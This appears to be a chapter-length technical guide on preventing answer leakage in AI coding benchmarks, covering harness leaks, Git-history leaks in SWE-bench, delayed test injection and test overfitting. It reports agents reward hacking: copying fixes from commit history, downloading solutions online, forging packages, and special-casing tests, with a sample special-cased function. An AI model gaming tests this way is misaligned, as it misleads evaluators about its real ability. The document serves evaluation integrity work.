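Blind re-implementation can't detect leaks. An instruction that contained the whole reference patch would easily pass this check, so someone still has to compare the text with the solution. One success also shows only that the instruction can lead to a passing solution, since another engineer might read it differently and fail.

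Repairs like these can change scores a lot with little effect on the order of the systems. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. The defects included instructions with too much information, tests that checked too little and outdated environments. After the repairs, scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking stayed nearly the same (rank correlation 0.958).

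### Clinical notes that contain the diagnosis

Medical records can cause both kinds of mistake at once. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can diagnose the cause of a patient's abdominal pain, using the discharge summary a doctor wrote at the end of the hospital stay. The patient had appendicitis, so the evaluator deletes the "Discharge diagnosis" line and every other use of the word "appendicitis". The summary still says that surgeons performed an appendectomy and explains how to care for the wound. Like the ruler in the mole photographs, these details exist only because a doctor had already suspected or made the diagnosis.

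The evaluator might then delete every sentence that points to the appendix. That could remove the pain in the lower right abdomen and the swelling visible on a scan, which are the findings a doctor would use. A model's failure on the remaining text would not show that it was bad at diagnosis.

It is safer to choose a moment in the patient's stay and give the model only what the staff had written by then. For a test of diagnosis on arrival, that means the patient's account, the examination and the first blood results. The evaluator might also include the scan report. Its description of a swollen appendix is evidence, but a closing line such as "consistent with acute appendicitis" is the radiologist's diagnosis. That line belongs in the prompt only if the model is supposed to act on a specialist's conclusion rather than interpret the findings itself.

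Checking the date on a note is not always enough to keep the answer out of the prompt. A patient transferred from another hospital may arrive with a letter that names the diagnosis. The receiving doctor had that letter, so a test of what to do next can include it, but in a test of diagnosis it is better to leave the patient out.

### Text that the harness adds

Even if the task text is clean, the harness can add the answer when it builds the prompt or prepares the model's working directory. This is easy to do by accident because a dataset record can hold the answer alongside the task. For example, SWE-bench publishes a version with a ready-made prompt in a field called `text`, which already includes the files that the gold patch edits. The same record holds the gold patch, the tests and the comments. A harness that reads the wrong field or passes on the whole record gives the model information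 that the evaluator meant to withhold.

On some leaderboards, the people who submit a system also supply its harness. The DebugML audit (2026), which searched transcripts for cheating, found that the harnesses of some leading Terminal-Bench 2 submissions had passed answers to the model. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several cases.

Pilot, an agent from QuantFlow, uploaded the `tests/` folder of each task as part of its setup. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its internal testing code for the submission. The maintainers removed Pilot from the leaderboard and invited QuantFlow to resubmit. OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions in its program file. The maintainers removed it too, and OpenBlock apologized publicly.

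ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing guidance for the work ahead in a file called `AGENTS.md`. The maintainers report that the agent repeatedly downloaded a solution from the internet and put it in this file. They set the scores of those trials to zero but did not remove the submission. This case is harder to classify than Pilot's because the answer wasn't in the harness beforehand. The agent fetched it during a preparatory step that the harness had set up, and the answer then became part of the model's instructions.

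Terminal-Bench treats it as cheating when a submitter alters the benchmark to an agent's advantage or gives the agent information about particular tasks. It uses "reward hacking" for a model that exploits a loophole, for example by finding solutions online. The distinction helps the maintainers decide whether to remove a whole submission or only rescore some trials, but it matters little for interpreting the score, because the model had the answer either way.

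An evaluator has to inspect what the model receives, because reading the benchmark's task descriptions would not have revealed any of these problems. One way is to run the harness with a dummy in place of the model, save the complete prompt and a list of every file the dummy could open, and compare both with the information boundary. This would have exposed Pilot's test folders immediately. It might have missed ForgeCode's file, which did not exist until the agent began working, so the evaluator should also save any text that the harness adds later. A search of the program file would miss encrypted answers like OB-1's, but they would become readable once the program decrypted them for the model.

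### Small cues that bring back a memorized fix

A prompt can also help a model recall a solution from training without containing any part of that solution. In OpenAI's February 2026 study, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username patch from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat and Claude Opus 4.5, with 15 turns per task. GPT-5 could change its questions, the system prompt and the opening words of the other model's reply, and it adapted its approach based on what had worked. After each turn, a judge model rated how much specific information the other model had revealed. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest examples by hand.

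GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a sentence saying that something "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It completed the sentence and named the file, the function and the new condition, which stops a login attempt if the username or password is missing.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch, but the model put the same two added lines in a different place. The gold patch first checks whether the caller has given the username under another name, such as an email field, and only then tests whether the username is missing. GPT-5.2 put the test first, so its patch would break login for everyone who gives the username under another name. The model clearly remembered the key idea, and it had called its patch approximate.

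The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence of a memorized fix. GPT-5 told Claude that the issue was about stopping an automatic conversion in Astropy, a software library for astronomers, and asked for the code involved. Claude named the right file and function and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the fix consisted of deleting those lines, so they appear in every copy of Astropy from just before the fix. Claude could have learned them without seeing the fix, and GPT-5 had already told it that the conversion was to stop. In a normal run, Claude would have had access to this code anyway.

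These probes can show that a model has memorized something, but not how often this affects its score. OpenAI published examples rather than the share of tasks that each model could recall, and an ordinary evaluation does not use 15 turns to get a model to recite what it memorized. The Django task that needed the unstated parameter `edit_only` is better evidence that memorization can affect a score, because GPT-5.2 recalled the name while trying to solve the task.

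Some cues are easy to remove. Fixing a bug does not require the task's identifier, which in SWE-bench combines the project's name with the number of the pull request that fixed the bug. The evaluator can leave the identifier out of the prompt and give the working directory a random label. The evaluator can also remove the benchmark's name and any links to the issue. Version numbers need more care, because a developer may need to know which version has the bug.

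But the description of the bug has to stay, and it may be enough by itself to cue the model's memory of the fix. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) tested this by giving two Claude models only the text of an issue from SWE-bench Verified and asking which files were relevant. They then repeated the question with a list of the project's file paths, and did the same with two other benchmarks, BeetleBox and SWE-rebench. A model that has only the issue text can't search the code, so it has to rely on clues in the text, general knowledge of the project or memory of the fix. Comparing results across the benchmarks helps to separate these explanations, because all three include popular Python projects. If a model did much better on one benchmark, the evaluator would have reason to suspect memory, but would first need to check whether that benchmark's issues mentioned more file names.

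## Removing the answer from the working environment

Even if the prompt doesn't reveal the answer, an agent may find the fix on disk, because resetting a cloned repository to the base commit can leave the later commits there.

### Why a reset leaves the fix behind

Most developers track versions of their code with Git. Git stores each commit as an object that holds a snapshot of the files, a message and links to the commits before it. Branches and tags are names that point to commits. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that moving or deleting a name changes which commits Git can reach by following names and links, but doesn't delete the commits. An unreachable commit stays on disk until someone prunes it or Git's own clean-up removes it. By default, the clean-up keeps recent objects and anything still listed in the reflog, which records where each name used to point.

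Suppose a project has four commits, A, B, C and D, in that order. B is the base commit, C contains the fix, and the main branch points to D. The evaluator prepares the repository as follows.

| Step | What still leads to C | Is C on disk? |
|---|---|---|
| Clone the repository | The main branch, through D | Yes |
| Switch to B | The main branch, through D | Yes |
| Delete every branch and tag that points past B | The reflog | Yes |
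| Clear the reflog | Nothing | Yes |
| Prune unreachable objects | Nothing | No |

The fix remains in the working environment until the last step. After the second step, the files already look exactly as they did before the fix, so an evaluator who checks only the files will wrongly think the job is done.

### The leak in SWE-bench

In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents were reading later commits during SWE-bench Verified runs. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on version 5.2.4 of pytest, a program that runs tests for Python projects. It listed the commits on every branch, found that a later version had fixed the bug, and concluded that it should apply the same fix.

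The SWE-bench maintainers confirmed the flaw. They had code to remove later history and had wrongly believed it was enough. One maintainer said the leak had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs and did not change the overall picture. Critics pointed out that the team had made only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old transcripts, so it couldn't know how small the fraction was.

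CAISI, the US centre whose transcripts Hamin and Edelman searched, found some support for the maintainers. In its SWE-bench Verified runs, Claude Opus 4 sometimes read later commits, but never the one that fixed the bug it was working on. At least one run still leaked information, though, because Opus 4 found a later commit that changed tests related to its issue. Li and colleagues' experiments with hints showed that information from the tests can help an agent a great deal.

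*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse later case, in which IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the commit history. The maintainers had noticed the behaviour only in recent models, so their estimate may well have been right for the runs that existed in September 2025, but it was a poor guide to the models that came next.

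The maintainers repaired the images, the stored templates from which evaluators start containers. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that they first removed the later history, then cleaned the images further in early 2026. These repairs don't change copies that people have already downloaded. Cursor, the coding-tool company where Jain works, had copies that predated the first repair, so its agents could still find the fixes.

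Developers also train models on such images, rewarding the model when its patch passes the tests. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a training experiment on unrepaired images in which the developers counted Git commands typical of a search for later commits. They then switched to the newest SWE-bench images for evaluation and applied the same repair to the training images they had built.

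### The same flaw in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro's public containers had the same flaw. Datacurve, a startup launching a rival benchmark, drew attention to it in May 2026. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve picked 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge the results. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 each took the fix from the Git history in more than 12% of the reviewed runs. These runs made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. The figure for Gemini models was around 1%, and Datacurve found no cases for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

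Each model had roughly 90 reviewed runs, so 12% is only about eleven. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 17 models on all 731 public tasks. Each model ran in the original containers and in copies with the same files but no later history. The agents had no internet access in either case. The table shows seven of the models.

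| Model | Solved in original containers | Solved with later history removed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.47% | 55.90% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |

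None of the other ten models changed by as much as two points, and differences that small may be due to chance. The leak therefore helped a few models a lot and most of them very little, which distorted comparisons between models as well as individual scores. For example, Qwen3-Coder Next scores slightly higher than Opus 4.6 in the original containers but seven points lower when the later history is removed.

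The lower score for Qwen3-Coder Next is probably more accurate. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives 42.7% on SWE-Bench Pro with one harness, after the developers removed branches, tags and remotes (the repository's links to copies elsewhere). That is close to the 43.39% that Gupta and colleagues measured.

Gupta and colleagues also found that models other than Claude read the history. In 5.33% of tasks, GPT-5.4 opened the exact commit with the fix and then passed, compared with 4.67% for Opus 4.6. Datacurve may have missed this behaviour in GPT-5.4 because it looked at only 30 tasks, or its harness may have made the behaviour less likely.

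The effect of a leak depends on the harness and the prompt. Jain found that Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on the same benchmark when Cursor sealed both the history and the web. Jain also notes that the model tried to find the fix more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping. Gupta and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 27B a more direct instruction, telling it to read a file's history before editing the file and to search all branches for names mentioned in the task. Its score in the original containers rose from 51.40% to 66.81%. With the usual prompt and the later history removed, it scored 49.68%. Reading a file's history is ordinary advice for a programmer, so a prompt can greatly increase the effect of a leak without its author intending it.

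### Deleting later history or replacing all of it

Evaluators have two main ways to remove the fix from the repository. They can delete only what came after the base commit, or replace the whole history with a single new commit that contains the old code.

The first method is to remove the solution from the repository's Git history, as Rajendhran describes in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*. Rajendhran's company, Superconductor, tests agents on tasks from its own codebase. An audit found that agents had retrieved the developers' solution in 49 of 339 runs, reusing it directly in 32 and relying on it without copying it in the other 17. The company then added a preparation step that keeps the base commit and its ancestors, removes all other refs and remotes, clears the reflog and prunes unreachable objects. It also blocked access to GitHub. In the new runs, the company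 found no references to later commits, and the agent that had ranked first fell to eighth.

According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, the group also removes all history after the original issue when it starts a container, and it allows no network access. Removing history by date alone can leave the fix in the repository, because developers sometimes fix a bug on a development branch before a user of the released version reports it. It is safer to keep only the base commit and the earlier commits it builds on.

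The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, uses the second method for SWE-Bench Pro. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the image gives the agent a new repository with one commit, and the scoring script restores the original history. Jain's harness does much the same. Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, uses a variant in which the container holds the real base commit but no commits before or after it.

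Evaluators have to restore the original Git history for scoring because a project's build or tests may depend on it. For example, some Python projects get their version number from Git tags, so a correct patch may fail if the tags are missing.

CAIS's design keeps the original history in a hidden folder inside the image while the agent works, so an agent that searched the whole disk might find it. The evaluator can avoid this risk by storing the history outside the container and copying it in only after the agent has finished and the harness has saved the patch. CAIS warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive and that the official SWE-Bench Pro images for Harbor, the evaluation framework it uses, may still be unpatched.

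Replacing the whole history makes the task less realistic. A developer who finds an odd condition in the code can look up the commit that added it and may learn that it prevents an older bug. They can also search the history for the change that introduced the new bug. An agent with a single commit can't do either. Agents use Git in ordinary work, since all 339 agents in Rajendhran's audit ran Git commands and most never retrieved the solution.

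There is little evidence on how much this hinders models in practice. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports an experiment with a model whose harness restricted Git commands. Lifting the restriction slightly lowered the model's score, so the model does not seem to have needed the restricted commands. But the restriction had applied throughout its training, so it may never have learned to use Git well. The restriction might lower the score of a model with more Git practice.

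Deleting only the later history keeps the repository almost fully realistic, because a developer at the time would not have had those commits either. But it is easier to get wrong than replacing the whole history with a single new commit, where any other history left in the repository is obviously a mistake. The evaluator has to find every name, log entry and stray object that leads to a later commit, and SWE-bench's maintainers needed more than one attempt.

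The single commit is probably better for a benchmark that compares how well models fix bugs, as long as every model gets the same one. If the evaluator wants to know how an agent would perform in a company's real repository, the earlier history should stay, and the evaluator must spend more time checking that the later history is gone.

### Answers elsewhere in the image

Models trained in leaky environments tend to keep looking for the fix after evaluators have removed it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes new kinds of search that appeared late in training, when the branches and tags were already gone but the network was open. Gui saw nearly every tested model search sealed containers, though the link to leaky training is Gui's inference. Some of these searches went beyond the repository to the rest of the disk, so evaluators need to check more than the Git history.

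A program installed in the working environment can be newer than the bug the agent is asked to fix. Jain describes a task from SWE-bench Multilingual based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but the image dated from after the fix, so that copy worked correctly. The agent inferred that a fix existed and started to look for it.

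The installed copy contained no readable source code, but an agent could still run it on any input and see the correct output. The evaluator should remove any installed copy of the project under repair, including copies inside other packages, or replace it with a version from before the fix. Unrelated tools can usually be as new as the evaluator likes.

Packages of source code are riskier still, because they can contain the fix itself. In CAISI's SWE-bench Verified runs, agents had to get newer versions of the code over the internet. Blocking internet access would not help if the image already held a newer version, perhaps in a package manager's cache of downloaded files. In Gui's experiment, models searched package caches but did not find the answer there, so clearing the caches is a precaution, though it takes little effort.

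Configuration files, like dataset records, can hold the answer alongside the task. CAISI discovered this problem in its own runs of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string. Agents found one of these strings in a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it.

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to look for such flaws systematically. It directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark and demonstrate any flaw it finds, and they ran it on ten popular benchmarks. One of their eight classes of flaw is "answers shipped with the test", meaning the agent being tested can reach the reference solution while it works. They list it as a major flaw in two of the benchmarks, MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, and WebArena, which has 812 tasks on websites. WebArena's configuration files contain both the instructions and the reference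 answers, so an agent that can open the file for its task can read the answer.

The audit proves that the answers were accessible, but not that any model had used them in an ordinary run, so it doesn't justify subtracting a particular amount from published WebArena scores. The flaw is still worth fixing, and the simplest repair is to split the file. The agent's container gets the instructions, and the scoring program keeps the answers on a separate machine or in a separate container.

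One round of patching may not be enough. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch the flaws in several benchmarks and then ran BenchJack again. WebArena needed up to three rounds before BenchJack stopped finding ways to pass tasks without doing them. Benchmarks that ran the agent and the scoring program in the same environment were much harder to repair, because each patch left other ways to exploit the benchmark.

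### Inspecting an image before use

It makes sense to start with the images that many tasks share. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench builds its images in three stages: a base image, an environment image with the installed packages, and an image for each task. The 850 Django tasks use 12 environment images, so a package that is too new in one of them could affect about 70 tasks. After checking the shared images, the evaluator can take the following steps for each task.

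1. Record the image's build date and exact identifier, and compare them with the benchmark's list of repairs. An image with the right name may still be an old copy.
2. Start the container as the harness would, with the agent's own permissions, and carry out the remaining checks from inside it. The build script describes what should be there, which may differ from what is there.
3. List every commit in the repository's storage, including those that no branch or tag leads to. Each should be the base commit or one of its ancestors. If the evaluator has replaced the history, there should be only one.
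4. Search the storage for the fixed versions of the changed files as well as for the commit that made the fix. Developers often copy a fix to other branches, where it has a different commit identifier. Git identifies a file's contents separately from the commit, so an exact copy of the fixed file will show up wherever it came from. A match in the earlier history can be innocent if the fix restored an older version.
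5. Look for other copies of the project on the disk, such as the folder from which the evaluator made the clone. This includes any original history that the evaluator has set aside for scoring.
6. Compare the installed programs and packages with the date of the base commit. Check the project under repair and anything that bundles it, and empty the package caches.
7. Search all readable files and environment variables for distinctive lines of the gold patch, for reference answers and for material from the hidden tests. Configuration files and leftover build logs deserve particular attention.
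8. Ask a person or an agent who hasn't seen the solution to spend some time looking for it in the container. Wang and colleagues include a similar trial attack in their own checklist of 30 questions, to be run before a benchmark's release.
9. Run the full scoring process on the sealed image, once with the gold patch and once with no patch. The gold patch should pass and the unchanged code should fail. If the gold patch fails, the cleaning has probably removed something that the project needs.

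The evaluator should repeat these checks whenever someone rebuilds the image, because a rebuild may download newer packages or clone the repository again with its full history.

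## Holding back the tests until the answer is fixed

An evaluator who has cleaned both the prompt and the image can still leak the answer by adding the hidden tests too early. A test specifies what the correct program does and often includes the expected output. With delayed injection, the harness prevents this leak by adding the tests only after the model's answer is final.

### What one visible test gives away

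Suppose a program for sharing restaurant bills contains this function, which takes the total in cents and returns what each person owes:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

The `//` sign divides and throws away the remainder. A user complains, "The shares don't always add up to the bill." The developers' test is a single line, which passes if the two sides are equal:

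```python
assert split_bill(1000, 3) == [334, 333, 333]
```

The old function returns three shares of 333 cents, so the test fails.

With only the complaint, a programmer has to work out that the shares go wrong when the bill doesn't divide evenly, and then decide who pays the leftover cents. The test settles both points. It contains a bill that triggers the bug, and in the expected list the first person pays the extra cent. A model that sees the test could use it to write a proper fix, or it could write this:

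```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    if total == 1000 and people == 3:
        return [334, 333, 333]
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

Programmers call this special-casing. The new lines check for the test's exact input and return the expected list. The test passes, but the function is still wrong for every other uneven bill. A second test that the model hasn't seen exposes the patch:

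```python
assert sum(split_bill(1001, 3)) == 1001
```

The patched function returns three shares of 333, which add up to 999. A real fix, which hands out the leftover cents one at a time, passes both tests. Showing the model the second test would defeat that test's purpose, because the model could special-case it too.

An unseen test catches special-casing, but it can miss other ways a model benefits from the leak. A model might read the expected list, infer the rule about leftover cents and write a correct general fix, which would pass both tests.

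The complaint also doesn't state who should pay the extra cent, so before hiding the first test, the evaluator should either add that rule to the task or check only the total.

Special-casing appeared early in research on code-writing models. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP, a benchmark of 974 short Python problems with three tests each. The prompt included all three tests. One problem asks for a function that recognizes Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. Only one of its tests uses a real Woodall number, 383, and the model wrote a function that accepts 383 and rejects everything else.

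### The procedure step by step

For a code-repair task, delayed injection works as follows.

1. **Prepare the base version.** The harness starts a container with the code at the base commit and the task text, but nothing marked "scoring only". The agent then has no hidden tests to read or run.
2. **Run the model.** The harness returns no results from the hidden tests during the run, so the model can't adjust its answer to them.
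3. **Stop the model.** When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the harness ends its process and anything it left running in the background. Otherwise the agent could go on editing after the tests arrive.
4. **Save the change.** The harness copies the patch out of the container and records a checksum, a short code that would differ if anyone altered the file. From this point the answer is fixed.
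5. **Start a fresh container.** It comes from the original image, so nothing the agent did to its own container can affect the grade unless it is in the patch.
6. **Apply the change.** The harness applies the patch once to the base commit, and nobody repairs it by hand. A person who corrected a malformed patch would be adding their own work to the model's.
7. **Add the hidden tests.** The harness first restores any test files that the patch changed, which stops a patch from weakening the tests that will judge it.
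8. **Run the tests.** The harness runs the pass-to-pass tests as well as the fail-to-pass tests, to catch a patch that fixes the reported bug and breaks something else.
9. **Record the result.** The harness lists every expected test by name and counts a missing result as a failure. A patch then can't pass by preventing the tests from running.

Several of these steps involve choices that the evaluator should make in advance, such as how to grade an agent that runs out of time. In the study behind SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs, and 65 of those still passed. Counting unfinished runs as failures would have lowered the model's score by about ten percentage points.

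The order of steps 6 and 7 matters too. The original SWE-bench harness added the tests before it applied the model's patch, so a patch that edited the same test file could overwrite the new tests or conflict with them. Adding the tests last prevents the overwriting, but conflicts can still occur unless the harness also resets the files. Dan and colleagues found 44 runs in which the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change, so the test patch failed to apply and the agent got no credit.

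In one of these tasks, from a program called Flipt, every correct solution had to update a sample configuration file that the hidden tests also changed. The old harness left the agent's version in place, so every correct solution conflicted with the tests. Before applying the test patch, the revised harness restores every file the patch changes. It also restores other test data that the agent changed and removes any test files the agent wrote that would conflict with the hidden ones.

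This reset replaced a line in the instructions telling agents not to edit tests. A reset is more dependable than an instruction, and it lets an agent update or add tests as a developer normally would. The reset must allow exceptions, because the developers' own patch sometimes changes test data. Dan and colleagues made them for six such tasks.

OdinEval's results suggest why step 8 needs both groups of tests. Qwen3.8-Max scored 96.4% on the measure for the reported bug but only 48.8% for complete repairs, which also require the project's other checks to pass. Xie and colleagues do not break down the difference, but many patches probably fixed the bug and failed another check.

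Repeated attempts can undo the benefit of a careful procedure. Xie and colleagues allow a repeat only when the connection to the model fails before any of its answer has arrived. Once the model has replied, its answer stands, even if the patch is malformed. Dan and colleagues were more lenient when they compared agent programs. They reran attempts that had timed out or crashed without a passing grade, and kept any pass. The comparison is fair because they applied this rule equally to every system, but rerunning only failures tends to raise scores. If the grading itself crashes, the evaluator can grade the saved patch again without involving the model.

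The same order works when the answer isn't code. For a set of exam questions, the harness saves the model's reply, closes the conversation and only then loads the answer key.

### When the tests arrive too early

DeepSWE shows how easy it is to get the timing wrong. Engineers wrote its 113 tasks for the benchmark instead of taking them from past pull requests. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, each task in version 1.0 is a folder with separate parts for the agent's prompt, the reference solution for reviewers, and the file `test.patch`. That file belongs in the repository only at grading time.

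Datacurve's own software, Pier, handles this. But a tester using a different harness gets the same folder and has to know when to use each part. Applying `test.patch` while setting up the repository can look like ordinary preparation. In 2026 an outside tester applied the test patches before the run, and then withdrew the results.

Withdrawing the scores was the right decision. When the tests are already in the repository, an agent can read them and run them after each edit until they pass. Transcripts could show which agents opened the tests, but not what patch an agent would have written without them. Getting a valid score requires running the agents again without the tests in the repository.

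The usual trial runs with the reference solution and the unchanged code don't show whether the hidden tests were added too early, because the results are the same either way. The evaluator needs a separate check just before the agent starts, such as searching the container for the names of the hidden tests. Any match is a reason to stop, unless the base commit already contained that test.

Putting the tests in the repository before the agent's answer is final is especially damaging to a benchmark like DeepSWE, because it loses much of what Datacurve gained by commissioning new tasks. Those tasks have no merged pull request behind them, so an agent can't find the fix in a later version of the project. When Datacurve published *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), it had searched the projects for similar changes up to 5 June and found none.

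### Why late tests are not enough

Version 1.0 of DeepSWE added the tests late but ran them in the container where the agent had worked. In version 1.1, Datacurve moved grading to a new container. The agent commits its work, a script extracts the commits as a patch, and the new container applies the patch and runs the tests. OdinEval separates the model from the grader even more strictly, as the table shows.

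| | DeepSWE 1.0 | DeepSWE 1.1 | OdinEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model run commands? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the grader receives | The container as the agent left it | The agent's committed changes | The text of one patch |
| When the tests arrive | At grading | At grading | After the model has written its patch |
| Where the tests run | In the agent's container | In a fresh container | On a clean copy of the base commit |

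In 1.0, anything the agent changed in the container could affect its grade. Dan and colleagues demonstrated the danger on SWE-Bench Pro, whose original harness also graded in the agent's container. That harness restored the test files before grading but not the installed programs. Their scripted agent left the source code alone and replaced a program the tests depend on with one that always reports success. It got full marks without fixing anything or seeing any tests.

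Real agents did something similar, though perhaps with a different aim. Some could not download a package they wanted because the network was closed, so they built a fake version or altered the stored copy. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also forged a package. All of these attempts passed in the agent's container but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a fresh copy of the image, because the patch did not include the forged files.

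An agent that made a fake package doesn't deserve the pass, even if it did so only to get the program running and not to deceive the grader. A maintainer who accepted the patch would receive only the changes in it, so the program wouldn't work on the maintainer's computer. Clean-container grading likewise tests whether the patch works without the fake package.

Three tasks out of 642 hardly change Gemini's score of 94.9%. But the two best systems in the study scored 99.4% and 99.1%, a difference of about two tasks, so a few forged passes could change which one ranks first.

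Datacurve's comparison of its two versions also suggests that the shared container had not inflated scores much. Of the ten model configurations run on both, six scored higher on 1.1 and four scored lower. The changes ranged from a 3.8-point loss for GPT-5.4 to a 9.1-point gain for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If agents had often passed 1.0 by tampering with their containers, most scores should have fallen. The comparison can't rule out a small effect, because Datacurve also repaired outdated dependencies and removed unreliable tests in 1.1.

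Grading in a clean container also protects honest agents from accidental failures. In their comparison of agent programs, Dan and colleagues graded in the container the agent had used. The grader ran JavaScript with one version of Node, and two of the programs came with another. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the project with its own version and the grader then crashed, which counted as a failure. A fresh container would probably have avoided the crash. In other cases, leftover compiled files made the grader run the old code instead of the agent's fix.

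Moving only the patch creates a risk of losing good work. In DeepSWE 1.1, the harness collects what the agent has committed, so an agent that solves the task but forgets to commit would presumably get no credit. The evaluator can tell agents to commit or have the harness also collect uncommitted changes. The fresh container must also have everything a correct solution needs. Dan and colleagues reopen the network for grading because 32 tasks need downloads at that stage. This is safer than opening it earlier because the agent has already stopped.

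A fresh container doesn't keep out an imitation of a missing library if the agent includes one in its patch, because the harness copies the patch across. The submitted code also runs alongside the hidden tests, so it could in principle read them while they run. Dan and colleagues therefore also inspect the patches for signs such as large new folders that imitate outside software.

Models in OdinEval can't tamper with the container because they can't run commands. Xie and colleagues give another reason for this restriction. If a model could run the build or the tests and see the output, a benchmark meant to allow one attempt would become an undeclared interactive session.

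But the restriction changes what the benchmark measures, because a model in OdinEval can't run the code and has to get the fix right by reading. That suits a controlled comparison of how well models write patches. The design of DeepSWE 1.1 is better for agents that will work with a terminal in practice, since it lets them run whatever they like and still keeps their containers from affecting the grade.

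### The case for showing the tests

Hidden tests can make a benchmark less realistic. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) lets agents read and edit the tests because programmers can usually do so in real projects. Some teams also write the tests for a new feature before the code (test-driven development). Their developers can legitimately use the new tests while writing the code, so a benchmark that withholds those tests doesn't reproduce the conditions they work in.

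Visible tests need a label, like any other hint, because they can make a task far easier. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) measured this effect in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, using five fairly small models and 148 hard tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python programming problems. Each task came with a short request and several tests.

| | Without the tests | With all the tests |
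|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in one attempt | 15.5% to 24.4% | 37.2% to 54.7% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of five attempts | 29.1% to 37.2% | 57.4% to 72.3% |

Each range covers the five models, so even the weakest result with the tests is better than the strongest without them. The right-hand column also includes runs in which the model was shown the tests but told not to use them to write its code. The models still did much better than without the tests, and some did better with the prohibition than without it. An evaluator who puts the tests in the prompt by mistake can't fix the problem by adding an instruction to ignore them.

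Showing about half of the tests produced a smaller gain. Ben Sghaier and colleagues read samples of the code and found that the models most often used the tests to refine their solutions. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning what the short request left out. That information is useful in real work, but the other models in a comparison wouldn't have it.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. Austin and colleagues compared prompts containing one of MBPP's tests with prompts containing three, and the two extra tests led to only three more solved problems. A table in the same paper gives a somewhat larger difference, from 55.2% with one example to 58.4% with three. With only the function's name in the prompt, the result was 43.2%. Most of the benefit apparently came from the first example, perhaps because it shows what the function takes and returns.

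They wrote tougher tests for 50 problems and concluded that fitting code to the visible tests was not widespread. The model had solved 33 of the problems by the original tests, and 29 of those still had a solution that passed the tougher ones, so about 12% of the apparent successes were wrong.

Hiding the original tests would not have caught all of those errors. One problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter. Every solution the model produced removed all occurrences, and they all passed because no test used a word containing the letter more than twice. A model that had never seen these tests could make the same mistake and pass, so delayed injection doesn't remove the need for thorough tests.

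*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens in code repair when a model revises a patch to pass a visible test. The study used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One program wrote the patches, and another used the issue and the old code to write a test for each bug. If a patch failed the generated test, a language model could revise the patch or the test, up to 15 times.

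In one task, Django's administration pages displayed a stored value as `{'foo': 'bar'}` instead of as JSON, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The first patch failed a generated test that used exactly this value. The revised patch converted the value to JSON and passed, but it displayed any value it couldn't convert as empty. It then failed the developers' hidden test, which included such a value and required Django to display it in its ordinary form.

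The model's patch worked for most values and didn't special-case `{"foo": "bar"}`. It is what one would expect if the model had stopped working on the problem once the visible test passed. Such a patch is harder to spot than one that contains the test's expected value.

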